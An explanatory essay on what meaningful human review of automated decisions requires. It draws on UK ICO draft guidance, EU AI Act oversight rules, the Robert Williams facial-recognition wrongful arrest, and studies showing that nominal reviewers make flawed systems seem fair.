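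The regulator published draft guidance on this test in March 2026. It was then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and became the Information Commission in September, with the same powers. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, lists what a human reviewer should do or have:

- review the decision when she can still affect the outcome
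- have the ability to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

In one of the guidance's examples, a human resources manager warns an employee about lateness after reviewing the records from an automatic clocking-in system. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock was ten minutes fast, the records might not show it, and the manager could review them as the example describes and still warn an employee who had arrived on time.

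The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends giving the person who reviews an automated decision all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and requiring her to consider any evidence the affected person provides. The employee would have a better chance in this kind of review, where he could produce a photograph of the clock next to his phone. Such a review is close to a reinvestigation, although the reviewer already knows the machine's verdict.

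The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Its draft guidance says that an organisation *must* make sure that the review is genuine and could change the decision, but only that it *should* give the reviewer the original facts, which leaves organisations some discretion.

The ICO also rejects spot checks as a substitute for either kind of review. Before decisions take effect, spot checks would leave some people's cases with no human involvement. Afterwards, the affected person has a right to initiate a review, which a spot check doesn't let her do. This position conflicts with the statistical case for redoing cases at random. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a year and has 340 hours to check them. It could spend two minutes on each decision or an hour on each of 340 random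 ones. The lender would probably learn more about how often the system is wrong from the random sample, but 9,660 applicants would have no human involved in their decisions. Data protection law gives rights to individuals, and an applicant who was wrongly refused gains little from learning that the system's error rate is low.

A lender that chooses the random sample can still use the system in Britain, but it has to treat its decisions as automated and provide the safeguards. A lender that gives its reviewer two minutes per application may have to do the same, unless the reviewer can take proper account of the data in that time.

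None of the guidance is final. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code, which it will take into account when enforcing the law.

### What the EU AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and it classes many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. The design must allow that person to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It must also allow them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it.

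An organisation that uses a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Article 14 doesn't generally require the overseer to see the underlying evidence or form her own view of it. A recruiter could understand a hiring system well, know about automation bias and have full authority to override a rejection, but never open the applicant's CV.

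Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing a face on a security video with a database of photographs. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt systems used for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can do serious harm.

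These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists the new dates.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies |
| British rules on automated decisions | Apply, but the new guidance is a draft |
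| AI Act: organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI | Applies |
| AI Act: no decision that harms someone's legal position may rest solely on a live biometric match by police | Applies |
| AI Act: human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems, including the two-person check | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: human oversight of high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

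### An arrest based on a facial recognition match

An American case shows what can go wrong when several people review a facial recognition match and nobody reinvestigates. In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A state police examiner ran a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. In a report to the Detroit police, the examiner described the match as an investigative lead and warned that it didn't justify an arrest.

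A detective put Williams's photograph in a set of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The examiner, the detective and the contractor had all looked at the match, but none had added independent evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so it isn't surprising that a person comparing the same images also saw a resemblance. The detective could have reinvestigated by asking where Williams was on the evening of the theft. Williams later found a video he had posted from his car at about that time.

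The EU's two-person check might not have prevented Williams's arrest. Two trained officers would probably have compared the faces more carefully than the contractor did, but both could have confirmed the match from the two pictures alone. They would also have known that the software had already chosen Williams, which could have biased them toward agreeing.

Detroit adopted a different rule in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Williams for $300,000. To arrest someone, its police now need evidence other than a facial recognition match or a photo line-up that follows directly from one. This rule regulates the evidence instead of the number of reviewers, so it addresses the mistake in Williams's case more directly.

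This happened to other people too. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments had arrested people identified by facial recognition without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. It knew of at least eight wrongful arrests after such matches. We can't calculate how often the software is wrong from these numbers, because nobody knows how many searches the police ran. Many of the departments had their own policies calling for other evidence, so a written rule evidently doesn't guarantee that officers will look for it.

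### How little review it takes to seem fair

Public pressure may not make organisations review decisions properly. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 91% of British adults were concerned that computers could make important decisions about them without human involvement, but people may be satisfied with very superficial involvement.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a person, an algorithm, or a person who had seen an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The researchers also varied how closely the human judge looked at the case. NJB's seminar notice on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, describes the two levels as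 a thorough review and a brief one.

Participants considered decisions made by an algorithm alone less fair than those made by humans. Adding a human reviewer removed this difference, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the case. The difference disappeared completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which an organisation adds a nominal reviewer to make a flawed system look legitimate.

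*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this. In its experiment, people also rated joint decisions by a human and an AI about as fair as purely human ones. But *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) suggests that the amount of human involvement can matter. In its study of predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, people considered a procedure fairest when humans used an algorithm but stayed highly involved. People may care more about the degree of involvement when choosing a general policy than when judging one court case, though the studies differed in other ways too.

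All these participants judged descriptions of decisions about other people. Someone who has just lost their own case after a 30-second review might be less forgiving. The experiments also measured whether a procedure seemed fair, and a procedure can seem fair while producing wrong verdicts. If people can't tell a careful review from a careless one, or don't mind which they get, organisations will face little public pressure to pay for careful ones.

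### Should the law specify access to the evidence?

A general duty to involve a competent person has some advantages. Reviewing a clocking-in record, a loan application or a cancer scan requires different kinds of evidence, and a parliament can't list them all. Regulators can explain what "meaningful" requires in each field and update their guidance as systems change. The duty also makes someone answerable for the decision. Even a reviewer who sees only the verdict and its reasons may notice an absurd result or show mercy where a machine would apply the rule.

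A reviewer required to go through all the evidence in every case would have to do much more work, perhaps without much benefit. Reviewers who spent 20 minutes researching each of an AI's answers were no more accurate than the AI. A law that gave reviewers access to the evidence would not by itself make them use it well.

The main objection to a vague duty is that a weak reviewer can leave the affected person worse off than no reviewer at all. Someone subject to a solely automated decision has a right to contest it and have a person look at it again. They lose the specific rights that come with automated decisions if the organisation can persuade the regulator that its reviewer was meaningfully involved. Organisations therefore have a reason to involve a reviewer just enough to stay outside the rules. The ICO observes that many already call their systems "decision support".

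*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes how oversight fails when the reviewer's role is mainly nominal. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were officially allowed to overrule it, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some managers discouraged or forbade it. Robodebt also had human reviewers, but many approved debt notices without properly checking them because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

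The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: access to relevant information, a practical way to intervene, the freedom to do so, and the intention to protect the people affected. Evidence alone would not have given the Polish advisers all four, and a Robodebt employee with a full file would still have had a target to meet. The paper also cites an experiment in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI than from an unfair one and tended to put their company's interests first.

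It makes sense to keep the standard for the original decision fairly general but legally require access to the evidence once somebody contests the decision. That would limit the extra cost to cases where a person thinks the verdict is wrong, and that person can often supply evidence the machine never had. The ICO's draft already recommends this, so lawmakers would mainly have to make the recommendation mandatory.

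Relying on complaints has a serious weakness, however. Some people won't know they can complain, or won't have the time. The right to contest a decision protects people from wrong accusations and refusals, but it doesn't help to find wrong approvals, because nobody complains about a mistake in their favour. A thief whom an AI wrongly clears of fraud, for example, will never ask for a human review.

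Regulators also need to know whether reviewers catch errors. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but that could mean anything from glancing at the verdict to redoing the investigation. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log every case in which a reviewer overrules the AI. A log with very few entries could mean that the system is accurate or that the reviewer approves its verdicts without checking them properly. Testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information would show which is true, but the toolkit suggests this only as an option.
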